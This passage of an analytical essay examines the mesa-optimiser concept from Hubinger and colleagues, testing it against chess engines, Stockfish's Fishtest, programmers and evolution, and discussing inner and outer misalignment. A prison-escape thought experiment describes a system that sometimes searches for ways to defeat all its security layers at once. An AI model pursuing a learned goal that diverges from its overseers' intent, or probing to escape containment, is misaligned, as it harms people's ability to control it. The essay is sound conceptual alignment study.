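But the rest of their argument relies on the requirement of learning. They infer that because nobody specified the mesa-objective, it may differ from the base objective. Their other safety concern is that a system might start optimising although its programmers never intended it to, whereas a chess engine's programmer intends it to search. Hand-written code can also have the wrong objective, as in Filan's badly labelled maze program, but somebody can find the mistake by reading the code. Without the requirement,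 "mesa-optimiser" would still have a clear meaning, but much of what the paper claims about mesa-optimisers would no longer follow.

Their remarks about chess suggest that they did have the condition in mind. The paper calls it making an optimiser when people write the tree search, and "producing a mesa-optimizer" when a hypothetical plain network develops one by itself. It also lists hard-coded search among the things that might make mesa-optimisers less beneficial, which would be odd if hard-coded search already made the system a mesa-optimiser.

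### The exclusion of hard-coded search

The paper also appeared as a series of forum posts, including *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, which discusses when training is likely to produce a search. In a comment on that post, one of the paper's authors stated the exclusion explicitly while replying to a reader who had asked about something else.

The post suggests that a system that can reason about how people optimise could reuse the same machinery to optimise for itself. The reader imagined a policy that used this machinery both to predict other agents and to make its own plans. Because the policy would decide how to use the machinery, it seemed to *contain* an optimiser instead of being one. The author answered that the machinery would all be learned, and that the post briefly discusses systems with hard-coded optimisation, "but those aren't mesa-optimizers". The reader replied that they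 had already understood this about learning, and that their point was the difference between containing an optimiser and being one.

The exclusion was therefore an aside in a reply that had partly missed the question, and neither person argued for it. It is still good evidence of what at least one of the authors meant. In the hard-coded systems in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, people write the search but the network learns the objective. If a hand-written search is enough to exclude those systems, the classical engine, whose objective is also hand-written, can hardly qualify.

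A commenter in an online discussion later made a similar point about AlphaGo, a Go program that combines neural networks with a hand-written Monte Carlo tree search. The commenter wrote that people do not normally use "mesa-optimiser" for optimisers that humans created, but gave no reason for the restriction. This seems a fair description of how specialists usually talk, although Filan used the word for his own maze program and Hubinger did not object.

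### The 2023 dispute over chess engines

Two commenters on LessWrong argued about the reason in 2023. One, who objected to counting chess engines, had been describing the dangers of language models in deliberately magical terms, saying that training might summon a "demon" into a network. This commenter defined demons as general intelligences with goals of their own.

The other commenter, the proponent, objected that "mesa-optimiser" is a wider term than "demon". A chess engine is an optimiser but is not general, so optimisers need not be demons, and narrow mesa-optimisers already exist. The proponent regarded generality as a matter of degree. For example, Deep Blue could play only chess, while AlphaZero could learn chess, Go or shogi.

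The critic agreed that a chess engine is an optimiser but denied that it is a mesa-optimiser. The critic wrote that chess engines "spring into existence fully formed" because humans hard-code them. On this view, nobody could reach one by repeatedly mutating another program according to a performance rule, and there is no gradual route from a classical engine to AlphaZero. The critic compared such designs to islands that very clever people had each reached separately. The critic concluded that we should not expect mesa-optimisers that arise naturally to resemble chess engines, and expected them all to be general. An example of a narrow mesa-optimiser, with a good argument for calling it one, would prove this expectation wrong.

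The proponent gave as examples humans, whose desires match evolution's criterion only roughly, and agents trained on mazes and simple video games that had apparently learned the wrong goal. The proponent also complained that the critic was changing the meaning of a standard term. The critic answered that humans are general, so they do not count against the claim, and that the game worlds were too simple to produce an optimiser, except in the weak sense in which a thermostat is one. The critic preferred to ask whether a second optimiser with a different objective helps to explain a system's behaviour, and knew of no real example where it does.

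The proponent argued that chess engines are optimisers and concluded that they are mesa-optimisers, without identifying a base optimiser. The premise about the programmer is meant to fill that gap. The critic did give a reason for excluding engines, but it combines a claim about the definition (a mesa-optimiser needs an incremental path of selection leading to it) with a claim about chess engines (they have no such path).

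The claim about the definition is wrong if the 2019 paper is the standard. Hubinger and colleagues discuss incremental paths, under the heading of reachability, only as something that local searches such as gradient descent need. They describe local search as a feature of almost every current training strategy, not as part of what makes something a base optimiser.

It also mentions a hypothetical base optimiser that looks for the shortest program that solves a task, and suggests that such a program would more plausibly be an optimiser. This base optimiser could test every program in order of length, which would be hopelessly slow but would not need a path of improvements. If the shortest program that played chess well turned out to be a tree search, it would be a mesa-optimiser by the 2019 definition, even if every slightly different program were useless. The lack of a path might explain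 why gradient descent does not produce a classical chess engine, but it cannot show that a chess engine fails the definition.

The claim about chess engines is also doubtful. A program that plays random legal moves should lose to one that looks one move ahead and counts pieces. The second program gives up its queen for a knight in the earlier example, but looking two moves ahead prevents this. A programmer can make that change by editing one digit in the code, and can adjust the values of the pieces just as gradually. A programmer who made such changes one at a time, and kept those that won more test games, would be following the kind of path that the critic said did not exist.

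The critic's argument is stronger when applied to the first working version of the search procedure. An engine with half a search procedure probably plays no better than one with none, so random changes to the code would be very unlikely to produce that first version. A programmer can write the whole procedure at once because they understand what it is for. Whether this still counts as searching among algorithms depends on the programmer and cannot be determined from the engine's code.

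Later research has also weakened the prediction that mesa-optimisers will always be general. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed plays only one game, yet gradient descent gave it a search procedure that does much more than a thermostat. This is close to the example the critic asked for, despite the doubts about the network's objective. Leela's network suggests that look-ahead can also develop gradually in chess. Neither result makes a hand-written engine a mesa-optimiser, because both networks learned their look-ahead.

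The simpler part of the critic's reason, that people hard-coded the engine, does not depend on incremental paths. Suppose a programmer wrote one engine and an exhaustive search through programs found an identical copy. If hard-coding disqualifies an engine, only the copy that the search found is a mesa-optimiser, even though both have the same evaluation function and play the same moves.

Being a *mesa*-optimiser depends partly on origin, since it requires a base optimiser. The distinction may still look arbitrary, because Hubinger and colleagues insist that being an optimiser depends on internal structure. But origin also makes a practical difference. The programmer knows what the evaluation function counts because they chose it, whereas the person who ran the exhaustive search has to read the code to find out. That might take an afternoon for a short chess program, but nobody may be able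 to do it for a large neural network.

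## The programmer as the base optimiser

If a hand-written chess engine has a base optimiser, the obvious candidate is its programmer. To meet the definition in Hubinger and colleagues' glossary, the programmer would have to be an optimiser that searches through algorithms.

People seem to meet the first condition. Hubinger and colleagues call the bottle cap's designer an optimiser. They also attribute human behaviour partly to optimisation algorithms that run in the brain, and refer to an objective function "stored in the human brain". A programmer's options are programs, so on this reading a programmer is a base optimiser whenever writing the engine involved searching through possible programs for one that does well on an objective.

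The main evidence against counting the programmer as a base optimiser is the paper's remark that "optimiser" generally means a straightforward algorithm, not an intelligent agent. The remark does not rule the programmer out, because it comes in a passage warning readers not to imagine a small agent inside the network, and a footnote allows that some of the paper's considerations apply to intelligent agents too.

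Hubinger and colleagues don't list those considerations, but some are easy to identify. Their toy model of optimisation power fits a chess programmer well. A programmer doesn't have time to write down a good reply to every position, so it is better to write a search that finds replies during the game. Reachability matters much less, because a programmer can write a whole search procedure at once. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that training selects mesa-optimisers by their output, not by their mesa-objective. That applies to programmers only if they choose between programs by watching them play.

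### Understanding a program and testing it

A programmer could work out that the engine's search formula needs a minus sign and write it in. Another could write one version with a plus and one with a minus, let them play a thousand games, and keep the winner. Both would end up with the same line of code, but only the second programmer clearly searched through algorithms according to an objective, since the first may never have considered another version.

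A programmer who copies the formula from a textbook searches even less, since whoever devised the method already did that work. So two people could type the same program and only one of them would be a base optimiser. The difference would lie in their thinking, which is at least as hard to inspect as a neural network.

The looser definition in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) avoids part of this difficulty. It counts an algorithm as optimisation if one can naturally interpret it as doing significant computational work to find something that scores high on an objective. The programmer who worked out the minus sign arguably did such work, unlike the one who copied it. But this definition does not require anyone to have compared programs, and comparing programs is what made programming look like training.

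The philosopher Daniel Dennett draws a related contrast in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) between a termite castle and Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that looks remarkably like it. No termite has a plan of the castle or knows what its parts are for. The castle results from many small local actions, and natural selection shaped the habits behind them without foresight. But Gaudí had drawings and reasons for his choices before the builders carried them out. Dennett says the termites have "competence without comprehension". He treats the difference as a matter of degree, and much human design falls between the two, because people also tinker and copy things they only partly understand.

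Gradient descent, the standard example of a base optimiser, is at the blind end of this range. It finds parameters that lower the loss without any explanation of why they work, whereas a programmer usually has some foresight. This difference can't disqualify the programmer, because the glossary doesn't mention foresight, but it does affect how well the programmer knows what the finished program optimises for.

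### How Stockfish chooses its code

Stockfish, for years one of the strongest chess engines in the world, shows how closely programming can resemble selection. A neural network now scores its positions, but people still write its tree search, and since 2013 they have tested their changes on a system called Fishtest.

A developer submits a change to the code, called a patch. Volunteers' computers then download the current engine and the patched one and play them against each other, as Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains. A central server collects the results and stops the test once they are statistically significant. The Chessprogramming wiki lists 2,226 testers and 363 developers as of July 2024. By late 2026, Fishtest had played more than ten billion games.

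Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors, sets out the procedure. A patch begins with fast games, in which each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. If it passes, it goes on to games with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. During each test, the server compares two hypotheses about how much the patch changes the engine's strength:

$$\text{LLR} = \ln \frac{P(\text{results} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{results} \mid H_0)}$$

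H₁ is the more favourable hypothesis and H₀ the less favourable one. The patch passes if this log-likelihood ratio reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. Since ln(0.95/0.05) is about 2.94, these limits give a roughly 5% chance of a wrong decision when one of the hypotheses is exactly true.

The two hypotheses are very close together. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, H₀ is a gain of 0 Elo points and H₁ a gain of 2 in the fast games, while in the longer games they are 0.5 and 2.5. On the Elo scale, the usual rating scale in chess, a 2-point advantage means scoring about 50.3% instead of 50%. (Fishtest normalises the scale so that the expected length of a test does not depend on how many games are drawn.) The test is easier for patches that only simplify the code, with values of −1.75 and 0.25, because simpler code is worth having even if it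 adds no strength.

Differences this small take many games to detect. The guide's example is a patch that removed a few multipliers and a term for the number of pawns from part of the scoring. It won 10,234 and lost 10,021 of 38,008 fast games, then won 24,686 and lost 24,547 of 91,232 longer ones, for a total of 129,240 games. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes how the server reduces the number of games needed by analysing them in pairs. Each pair has five possible results, from two losses to two wins, which is more informative than counting single wins, draws and losses.

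The maintainers still review a patch that passes both tests, and they may reject it. They want a large benefit from anything that adds much complexity, and they ask the author to explain the reasoning behind the patch and why it improves the engine.

For numerical settings, developers can leave even the choice of value to an algorithm called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). In simplified form, it takes a setting v, plays a two-game match between engines that use v + c and v − c, and then makes this change:

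$$v \leftarrow v + c\,r\,(\text{wins} - \text{losses})$$

Wins and losses are those of the engine with the higher value, c is the size of the variation, and r controls how far the setting moves. If c is 8, r is 0.05 and that engine wins one game and draws the other, v rises by 0.4. Both c and r shrink during the run so that v can settle.

SPSA meets the definition of a base optimiser, whatever we think about human psychology, because it searches through versions of an engine with the objective of winning games. Ordinary patches come from a mixture of human reasoning and testing. People think of them, usually with some idea of why they should help, then use a match to test whether they work. A patch can pass even if its author's explanation is wrong. Developers need the match because they mostly can't say what the right move is in a given position, so they can't check strategy as they would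 check a program that adds up invoices.

Opinions differ about whether programmers' ideas or mass testing contribute more to Stockfish's progress. In *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, a forum thread from the system's early days, a poster with the username Houdini called mass testing "a necessary evil, a tool". The poster argued that anyone could buy a couple of cheap servers and play 100,000 games a day, but somebody still had to have bright ideas about evaluation and search, and fine-tuning alone would not gain much. Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in the twelve months after Fishtest began, which shows that the combination worked but not how much the tests and the ideas each contributed. Easier testing may well have encouraged people to try more ideas.

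If Fishtest has a base optimiser for ordinary patches, the best candidate is the whole arrangement of developers, matches and maintainers, because no single programmer both proposes the options and decides between them. Stockfish already used tree search when Fishtest started, so the tests have only ever compared one optimiser with another. The result would still be a mesa-optimiser under the glossary's definition, although the original worry was that search might appear where nobody had put it.

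### What happens to outer and inner alignment

Treating the programmer as the base optimiser has the odd consequence that outer alignment cannot fail. A programmer who wants an engine that wins, and writes the code with that in mind, selects for winning, so the base objective is identical to the intended goal. If the engine pursues something else, the mismatch must be between the base objective and the mesa-objective, which is a failure of inner alignment.

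Suppose the programmer wants the engine to win, but the evaluation function counts only material. The engine reaches a position where it can either give checkmate or safely capture a rook. Checkmate would win the game, but it takes no piece off the board, so it adds 0 to the score while the capture adds 5. The engine takes the rook. Later the opponent has only a king left and the engine still has its queen. The engine now gives checkmate and stalemate the same score, even though stalemate is a draw, because it is a queen ahead either way. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the fault is in what the evaluation function counts. Real engines avoid this by scoring checkmate far above any amount of material.

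This case fits what Hubinger and colleagues call *proxy alignment*, in which a mesa-optimiser pursues a stand-in for the base objective. Material is a good stand-in most of the time, since the player with more of it usually wins. But they had in mind stand-ins that arise through training, whereas this programmer chose one deliberately, because no engine can calculate most positions through to the end of the game.

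The classification changes if the programmer instead uses the same count to train a network. Suppose the network gains reward for each piece it captures, loses reward for each piece it gives up, and learns to search for lines that win material. It would also take the rook. But this would be a failure of outer alignment, because the network's mesa-objective matches the base objective, and the base objective differs from the intended goal.

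| How the programmer uses the material count | Base optimiser | Base objective | Mesa-objective | Where alignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes it into an engine as the evaluation function | The programmer | Winning | Material | Inner |
| Uses it as the reward for training a network | Gradient descent | Material | Material | Outer |

In both rows, a person wanted wins but wrote down material as the thing to count. It seems wrong to call this an inner failure in one file and an outer failure in another, particularly since both are fixed by correcting the line that specifies what to count. Inner alignment was supposed to be the difficult case, where no such line exists.

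Some coding errors are not reclassified this way. If the programmer forgets to include castling among the legal moves, the engine plays worse by its own objective, which is a failure of capability. But any error in the objective, including a reversed sign, becomes an inner alignment failure.

The outer gap disappears only if the programmer selects directly for what they want. If someone wants an engine for long tournament games but chooses between versions by playing fast ones, they are selecting for success in fast games, and outer alignment can fail again. Fishtest has a similar gap, because its developers want strong chess in general but its tests measure results against the current version of the same engine at particular speeds. The second round uses longer games partly to narrow this gap. So the more a programmer relies on tests, the more their situation resembles machine learning,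 and the better the concepts of outer and inner alignment apply to it.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain that they call one problem inner alignment because it is entirely within the machine learning system, and the other outer alignment because it is between the system and the humans outside it. If the programmer is the base optimiser, the "inner" problem includes what a person wants, and no human is left outside the system. Compared with the remark about intelligent agents, this is probably better evidence that their framework assumes the programmer is separate from the base optimiser.

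### Engineers one level higher

A LessWrong post about the human's role in mesa-optimisation treats engineers as a meta-optimiser rather than the base optimiser, because they do the job a meta-optimiser would do. They choose a network's architecture, adjust the settings of the training process and run experiments, usually to make the resulting system as capable as possible. On this account, the engineers tune gradient descent, the base optimiser, which may then produce a mesa-optimiser.

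Both kinds of alignment still apply here. The engineers have the intended goal, the loss function is the base objective, and the trained network may have its own mesa-objective.

Treating the programmer as the base optimiser also answers two arguments that mesa-optimisers are unlikely, both of which assume a fixed training set-up. The first is that even if a searching network would get the lowest possible loss, gradient descent is too crude to find it, because the region of parameters that leads to it is tiny or surrounded by worse solutions. The second is that current architectures can't support strong optimisation, for example because information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction only. (The post's author doubts this, since generating one token after another seems close enough to a loop.) But engineers who want capable systems will go on changing the set-up, and if optimisation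 makes systems more capable, they will tend to keep the versions that have it. If each set-up had an independent 1% chance of producing a search, 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one.

The argument seems right as a reply to claims about what current methods can never do. It is weaker as a prediction, because the attempts are not really independent and engineers notice a search only if it improves something they measure. The author also concedes that people who work on AI safety rarely make this mistake.

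Most engineers want a good network and see a better training process as a means to it, so they don't perfectly fit the glossary's definition of a meta-optimiser. A developer who sets up an SPSA run on Fishtest fits it better. The developer chooses which settings to tune, the range for each and the step size, and the contributors' guide recommends stopping the run if the values have barely moved after a few thousand games.

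The scheme does not identify a base optimiser for the classical chess engine, though. If the programmer is always a meta-optimiser, the base optimiser would have to be something between the programmer and the engine, and no such thing exists. One could say that the programmer becomes the base optimiser when no training takes place. Hubinger and colleagues allow some freedom of this kind when they discuss AI services that build other services. They write that the base optimiser of the final service could be the service just before it or the whole chain that led to it.

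If a programmer can count as a base optimiser, then in machine learning the engineers and gradient descent could together count as one. This would change the base objective. Engineers discard networks that have a low loss but behave badly, so the combined process selects partly for what the engineers want. Some outer alignment failures would then count as inner alignment failures. Whether a failure is outer or inner therefore depends on what one includes in the base optimiser.

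### Designing an optimiser and finding one

*Embedded Agency* offers a way to separate the cases without deciding what to call the programmer. Demski and Garrabrant use two headings to discuss the optimisers that an agent creates. *Robust delegation* is the problem of building a more capable successor that reliably pursues its builder's goals, as people try to do when they build AI systems. This is hard partly because the builder may be unable to specify those goals fully. *Subsystem alignment* is the problem of keeping the parts of a single agent from working against each other. In their example, an agent that builds houses starts a helper that cares only about stairs. The helper needs a narrower goal than the whole agent, but that goal should "point back" to the main one, so that the helper cares about stairs only as parts of houses.

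The engine that counts material is rather like the stair-builder, because nothing in its evaluation function refers to winning. Demski and Garrabrant think such problems "might not be that difficult" to solve for subsystems that humans design entirely, as long as the designers know how to delegate their goals. Chess programmers do know how, since the rules define winning exactly. Writing an evaluation function for what people want in general would be much harder, so an optimiser is not safe just because it was written by hand.

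A further difficulty arises when people have split a problem up as far as they can and have to rely on trial and error, because a search through a rich enough space may find something that does its own searching. Demski and Garrabrant introduce the term "mesa-optimizer" for a search process that another search process has found. They add that this may happen by accident or because engineers intended it, so their definition doesn't depend on intention. Under this definition, a classical engine whose author understood and designed its search is not a mesa-optimiser, even though the author delegated a goal to it.

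The survey is not entirely consistent about this. Its next paragraph widens the term to "any optimizer generated by the original optimizer", which would include the engine if its programmer were the original optimiser. Its headings are not sharply separate either, since it treats all its problems as aspects of a single one. For an agent that is part of the world, it draws no deep distinction between building a successor that shares the agent's goals and keeping the agent's own goals the same over time. But the distinction between designing an optimiser and finding one by search does explain why mesa-optimisers are a special worry, because search adds a second chance of misalignment. The engine's programmer can go wrong only in turning a goal into an evaluation function. People who train a network can go wrong in turning the goal into a loss, and the network's mesa-objective can then differ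 from that loss. This is true whether or not one calls the programmer a base optimiser.

Demski and Garrabrant also show how little testing can establish about a program that nobody understands. Suppose a program is meant to print only 1s, and printing a 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of length L that eventually print a 0, the largest number of 1s printed before the first 0 is a form of the Busy Beaver function, BB(L), which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. To be certain from its output alone that a program will never print a 0, a tester would have to watch it print BB(L) 1s. Averaging over all programs of that length hardly helps, because there are only exponentially many of them and BB(L)/exp(L) still outgrows every computable function.

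They remark that the problem would be easy if people could examine the code. That is reasonable for code that somebody wrote to be understood, but too strong for arbitrary programs, since no general method can decide whether a program will ever print a 0. Match results measure average strength, so they can miss rare faults. A fault that affected one game in a million would have only about a 12% chance of appearing even once in the 129,240 games behind the Stockfish patch. A developer who understands the code might find that fault by reading it.

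## Evolution as the base optimiser

In the oldest example of mesa-optimisation, natural selection is the base optimiser and human brains are the mesa-optimisers. Natural selection acts on brains only through their effects on reproduction, whereas a chess programmer can test an engine and also read its code.

In Hubinger and colleagues' example, evolution selects organisms, to a first approximation, for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success at passing on genes. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that selection has shaped. Human brains also run optimisation algorithms, so people can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary history, such as building computers. But people rarely care how common their alleles (gene variants) become in the population, and some decide not to have children. The objective in the brain therefore differs from the one evolution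 selected for.

Astral Codex Ten explains how people's goals diverged from what evolution selected for. Evolution gave people a sex drive, and before contraceptives, satisfying it usually led to children. Contraceptives broke that connection, but the drive stayed the same. Understanding why they have a sex drive doesn't make people want to reproduce instead.

Hubinger and colleagues put less weight on the comparison with evolution than many of their readers do. They call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", and write in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and that they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny. The comparison is still worth checking against their definitions, because people often cite humans as the one known case of a dangerous mesa-optimiser.

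### What inclusive fitness counts

The biologist W. D. Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in terms of offspring, as Wild and West (2026) explain in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. The calculation counts an individual's own adult offspring, excluding the effects of help or harm from others. It then adds the effects of the individual's actions on its neighbours' offspring, weighted by how closely the individual and each neighbour are related. The weight is 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/8 for a cousin and 0 for a stranger.

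If helping a relative costs the helper c offspring and gives the relative b extra ones, and r is their relatedness, selection favours helping when

$$rb - c > 0$$

Suppose a bird gives up one of its own chicks so that its full sister can raise three more. The helper's net gain in inclusive fitness is ½ × 3 − 1 = +½, so selection favours helping. For a half-sister it is ¼ × 3 − 1 = −¼, so selection opposes helping. The three extra chicks are credited only to the helper, so they aren't counted twice.

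Having no children is weak evidence that someone's behaviour departs from fitness, since a childless person who does a lot for a sister's family might have quite high inclusive fitness. Contraception is better evidence, because most people who use it are not doing so to help their relatives have more children.

### Whether selection maximises fitness

Textbooks in behavioural ecology often state that natural selection maximises fitness, but most population geneticists doubt it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch attributes part of the disagreement to the word "maximises", and distinguishes four meanings of it in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. One is that selection pushes a population's average fitness upwards. Another is that a population settles down only where its average fitness is at a maximum. A third is that a population settles down only when every organism has the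 best traits available to it. Birch argues in *Fitness Maximization* (2017) that none of the four implies any of the others.

In simple cases, average fitness goes up. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, and offspring resemble their parents exactly. The average is 2. In the next generation, three quarters belong to the more fertile type, so the average rises to 2.5. A general theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher equates the increase in average fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Variance is never negative, so the theorem seemed to imply that populations always become better adapted. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, Hamilton relied on this idea when he proposed that selection maximises inclusive fitness.

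Selection can lower a population's average fitness when each organism's fitness depends on what the others do. In a forest whose trees share a fixed amount of sunlight, for example, suppose each tree gets enough light for 10 seedlings when all of them are short. In any mixture of heights, a tall tree gets enough extra light for 6 more seedlings than a short one, but growing its trunk uses resources that would have produced 3. Tall trees therefore always do better than short ones and eventually take over. Once all the trees are tall, each again gets enough light for 10 seedlings but still loses 3 to growing its trunk, so selection alone has reduced average fitness from 10 to 7.

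Inheritance can also prevent evolution from giving everyone the best traits. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria better than people with none, but on average a quarter of the children of two such people have two copies, which cause severe anaemia. The population can settle into a balance in which the sickle-cell and normal variants both persist, so some people in every generation have traits that are far from the best.

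Samir Okasha and others discuss a newer interpretation of Fisher's theorem, under which it is exactly true but covers only part of the change in average fitness. Birch argues that the theorem, read this way, still does not show that natural selection maximises fitness in any biologically significant sense.

Each tall tree still produces as many seedlings as it can given what the others do, since a short tree in a forest of tall ones would produce only 4. The biologist Alan Grafen has long defended the view that organisms behave *as if* they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, and has tried to derive it from the mathematics of gene frequencies. Birch thinks the derivation does not establish a general principle. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept Birch's proposed resolution, which is to keep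 inclusive fitness as an organising framework even though such a principle is hard to prove.

Biologists also disagree about which quantity should count as evolution's objective. Wild and West defend inclusive fitness against a rival measure, "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the costs and benefits that an individual receives from others. Evolution has no equivalent of the loss function in a network's training code, where anyone can look up the base objective.

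### Whether selection contains an objective

Even if natural selection did maximise inclusive fitness, that alone would not make it an optimiser, just as keeping water in a bottle does not make a bottle cap an optimiser.

Natural selection includes something like a search. Mutation and the mixing of genes produce new variants, and some leave more descendants than others. But no part of the process contains a criterion and compares the variants with it. A slow gazelle gets eaten without anything having scored its speed. A genetic algorithm, a computer program modelled on evolution, also calculates a score for each candidate and keeps the best ones. The program is an optimiser by the 2019 definition because that score is part of it.

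*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* separates two uses of the word "fitness" that are easy to confuse here. The first describes how traits that help their bearers reproduce spread through a population. The second treats fitness as a goal that explains how all the parts of an organism fit together. Explaining evolution requires only the first, and that description can be accurate even if nothing in nature represents it.

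Jacob Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. Gradient descent would then calculate the same kind of update much more efficiently. If gradient descent is an optimiser, it may seem arbitrary to exclude evolution, which would be a slow and noisy version of it.

But the two processes resemble each other in their results, and the definition concerns how a process works inside. If births and deaths count as the calculation, it is hard to exclude a river, which also follows a gradient. On a strict reading, then, evolution is not an optimiser, so it is not a base optimiser, and human brains are not mesa-optimisers relative to it, even if they do search. The example works only with a looser definition, such as Demski and Garrabrant's.

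### Whether people are optimisers

The example also requires human brains to be optimisers. Matthew Barnett denied this in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), on the grounds that most human optimisation is implicit, as when people look for food, talk to each other or go to work. He thought that people usually consider at most three or four alternatives when they make a decision, so the decision depends mostly on the heuristics that suggest those alternatives. He also doubted that people use an explicit objective to compare even these few.

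Barnett supported this with the example of a network that plays a game he called Chests and Keys. The network moves along a wall until it sees a key, then goes to the key. An observer might model it as searching for ways to collect as many keys as possible, which would describe its behaviour fairly well. Looking inside the network would give a better model, because it only applies a rule. Barnett expected a better model to replace the search model of people in the same way once neuroscientists understood the details.

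A commenter asked why an objective encoded in a neural network's connections should not count as explicit. Barnett answered that something is explicit only if one can easily extract it, and predicted that extracting a coherent objective from a human brain would be very difficult. The Sokoban network's objective would probably fail this demanding standard too, because researchers had to reconstruct it channel by channel.

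Another commenter replied that people do sometimes optimise explicitly, for instance when they try to get out of debt. The commenter imagined an architect designing a prison for three prisoners. Alice eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as it helps her to escape. Carol reads, works and socialises, and would leave if she found an open door, but she never plans an escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day, but spends about half an hour, scattered through the day, watching the guards and exploring the grounds, and another half hour before sleep thinking hard about how to break out.

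Psychologically, Bob is much more like Carol, since they do the same things for the same reasons 96% of the time. But the prison architect should group him with Alice. If the prison has five layers of security that fail independently, and each works 90% of the time, Carol has a 99.999% chance of staying inside. Alice and Bob will look for a way to make all five fail at once. Alice will probably find one sooner, but not enormously sooner. The commenter concluded that what matters is whether explicit optimisation for a misaligned goal explains *any* appreciable part of a system's behaviour, even if it doesn't explain all of it.

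This seems right about the danger, and it fits the definition, which does not require a system to search all the time. A further reply in the thread pointed out that the difference still matters for solutions. Researchers who expect every dangerous system to be like Alice might look for a single objective in a network's parameters, and that method might not work on Bob.

The example also gives Bob a fixed goal, which most people lack. Someone may plan how to pay off a debt one month and how to get a child into a school the next. In this respect, human planning resembles the library search function, which has no evaluation function of its own. The prisoner example therefore shows that people are sometimes optimisers, but not that a person has a single mesa-objective that could be compared with fitness.

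A co-author of the 2019 paper joined the discussion and was happy to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimisers. He considered the main claim to be that a system's own goals generally differ from the criterion that selected it. Barnett's objection does not count against that claim, and neither does the variety of human goals, as long as few of those goals are fitness.

### The genome as source code

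So far, evolution has had the role of gradient descent. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability), Steven Byrnes instead gives it the role of the engineers who write the training code. He compares the human genome to the code for training a network to play Pac-Man, learning within a lifetime to the training, and the adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained network.

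Byrnes grants that evolution designed the brain's algorithm by a blind search, but he denies that AI developers will do the same. In his view, automated search is the best way to design algorithms that need little computation to run but are extremely complicated, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run and depend on a few simple principles, and he points out that people invented all the well-known ones. He allows a partial exception for GPT-3, an early large language model, because training gave it some ability to learn from its input, though he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI.

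Byrnes's comparison suggests lifetime learning as another base optimiser for the human mind. He thinks one part of the brain learns a model of the world and acts to obtain rewards, while another part calculates the rewards. If he is right, lifetime learning has an objective represented inside the system and natural selection does not, so lifetime learning fits the 2019 definition of a base optimiser better than evolution does.

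The choice of base optimiser changes what counts as misalignment. If the base optimiser is evolution, using contraception can count as misaligned. If it is the brain's reward system, so can turning down a device that would stimulate that system for the rest of your life because you would neglect your children.

| | Natural selection as base optimiser | Lifetime learning as base optimiser |
|---|---|---|
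| Base objective | Inclusive fitness | Innate reward |
| What it produces | The brain | The adult's learned goals and habits |
| Using contraception | Inner misalignment | Not inner misalignment, since the person still gets the reward |
| Refusing the device | Agrees with fitness | Inner misalignment, since the person gives up reward |

In the right-hand column, contraception exposes a gap between fitness and innate reward. Evolution is in the programmer's place here, but outer alignment means agreement with an intended goal, and evolution has no intentions. Strictly speaking, the standard example of misalignment is then neither outer nor inner misalignment.

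Lifetime learning does not fit perfectly either. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training ends, after which the system's output no longer depends on the base objective, but a person never stops learning. Byrnes writes that somebody whose learning had stopped would be like an amnesiac, unable even to carry on a conversation. He admits that dividing a system that keeps learning into an outer and an inner algorithm is not very helpful.

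### Old drives and new training runs

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) uses the same two levels to dispute the idea that humans went wrong when their environment changed. On that view, evolution trained humans in one environment and then deployed them in another, which had contraceptives and fast food. Pope argues that each person learns from scratch. Assuming two updates per second, he estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the balance of traits. He therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs in different environments.

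In terms of mazes, the usual account describes an agent that learned to reach red doors and then met blue ones. Pope's version describes a second agent, trained from scratch with the same code in mazes with blue doors. If the two agents end up with different goals, that does not show how either would behave in an unfamiliar maze.

This objection works well for learned goals but less well for the innate parts of the brain. A taste for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce, and babies are still born with it. The reward system has passed from one environment to another largely unchanged, even though everything a person learns from it is new. The example still shows a reward that stopped matching fitness, but that is a different problem from a mesa-optimiser that pursues the wrong goal.

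Pope concludes that human behaviour provides no evidence that AI systems will be misaligned with human values, which seems too strong. The two-level structure explains how the gap between fitness and human goals arose, so the example is a poor guide to the size of the gap in a system with a different structure. But humans are still an example of a selection process producing agents whose goals differ from what it selected for.

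### The defence of the analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the most prominent defenders of the comparison with evolution, which is central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training an AI to behave well does not give it the goals its trainers wanted. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used their example of food. Enjoying sweet and fatty things once led people to eat healthily. Technology then produced Oreos and Doritos, and a small difference between what people pursued and what had helped them in the ancestral environment became a large one.

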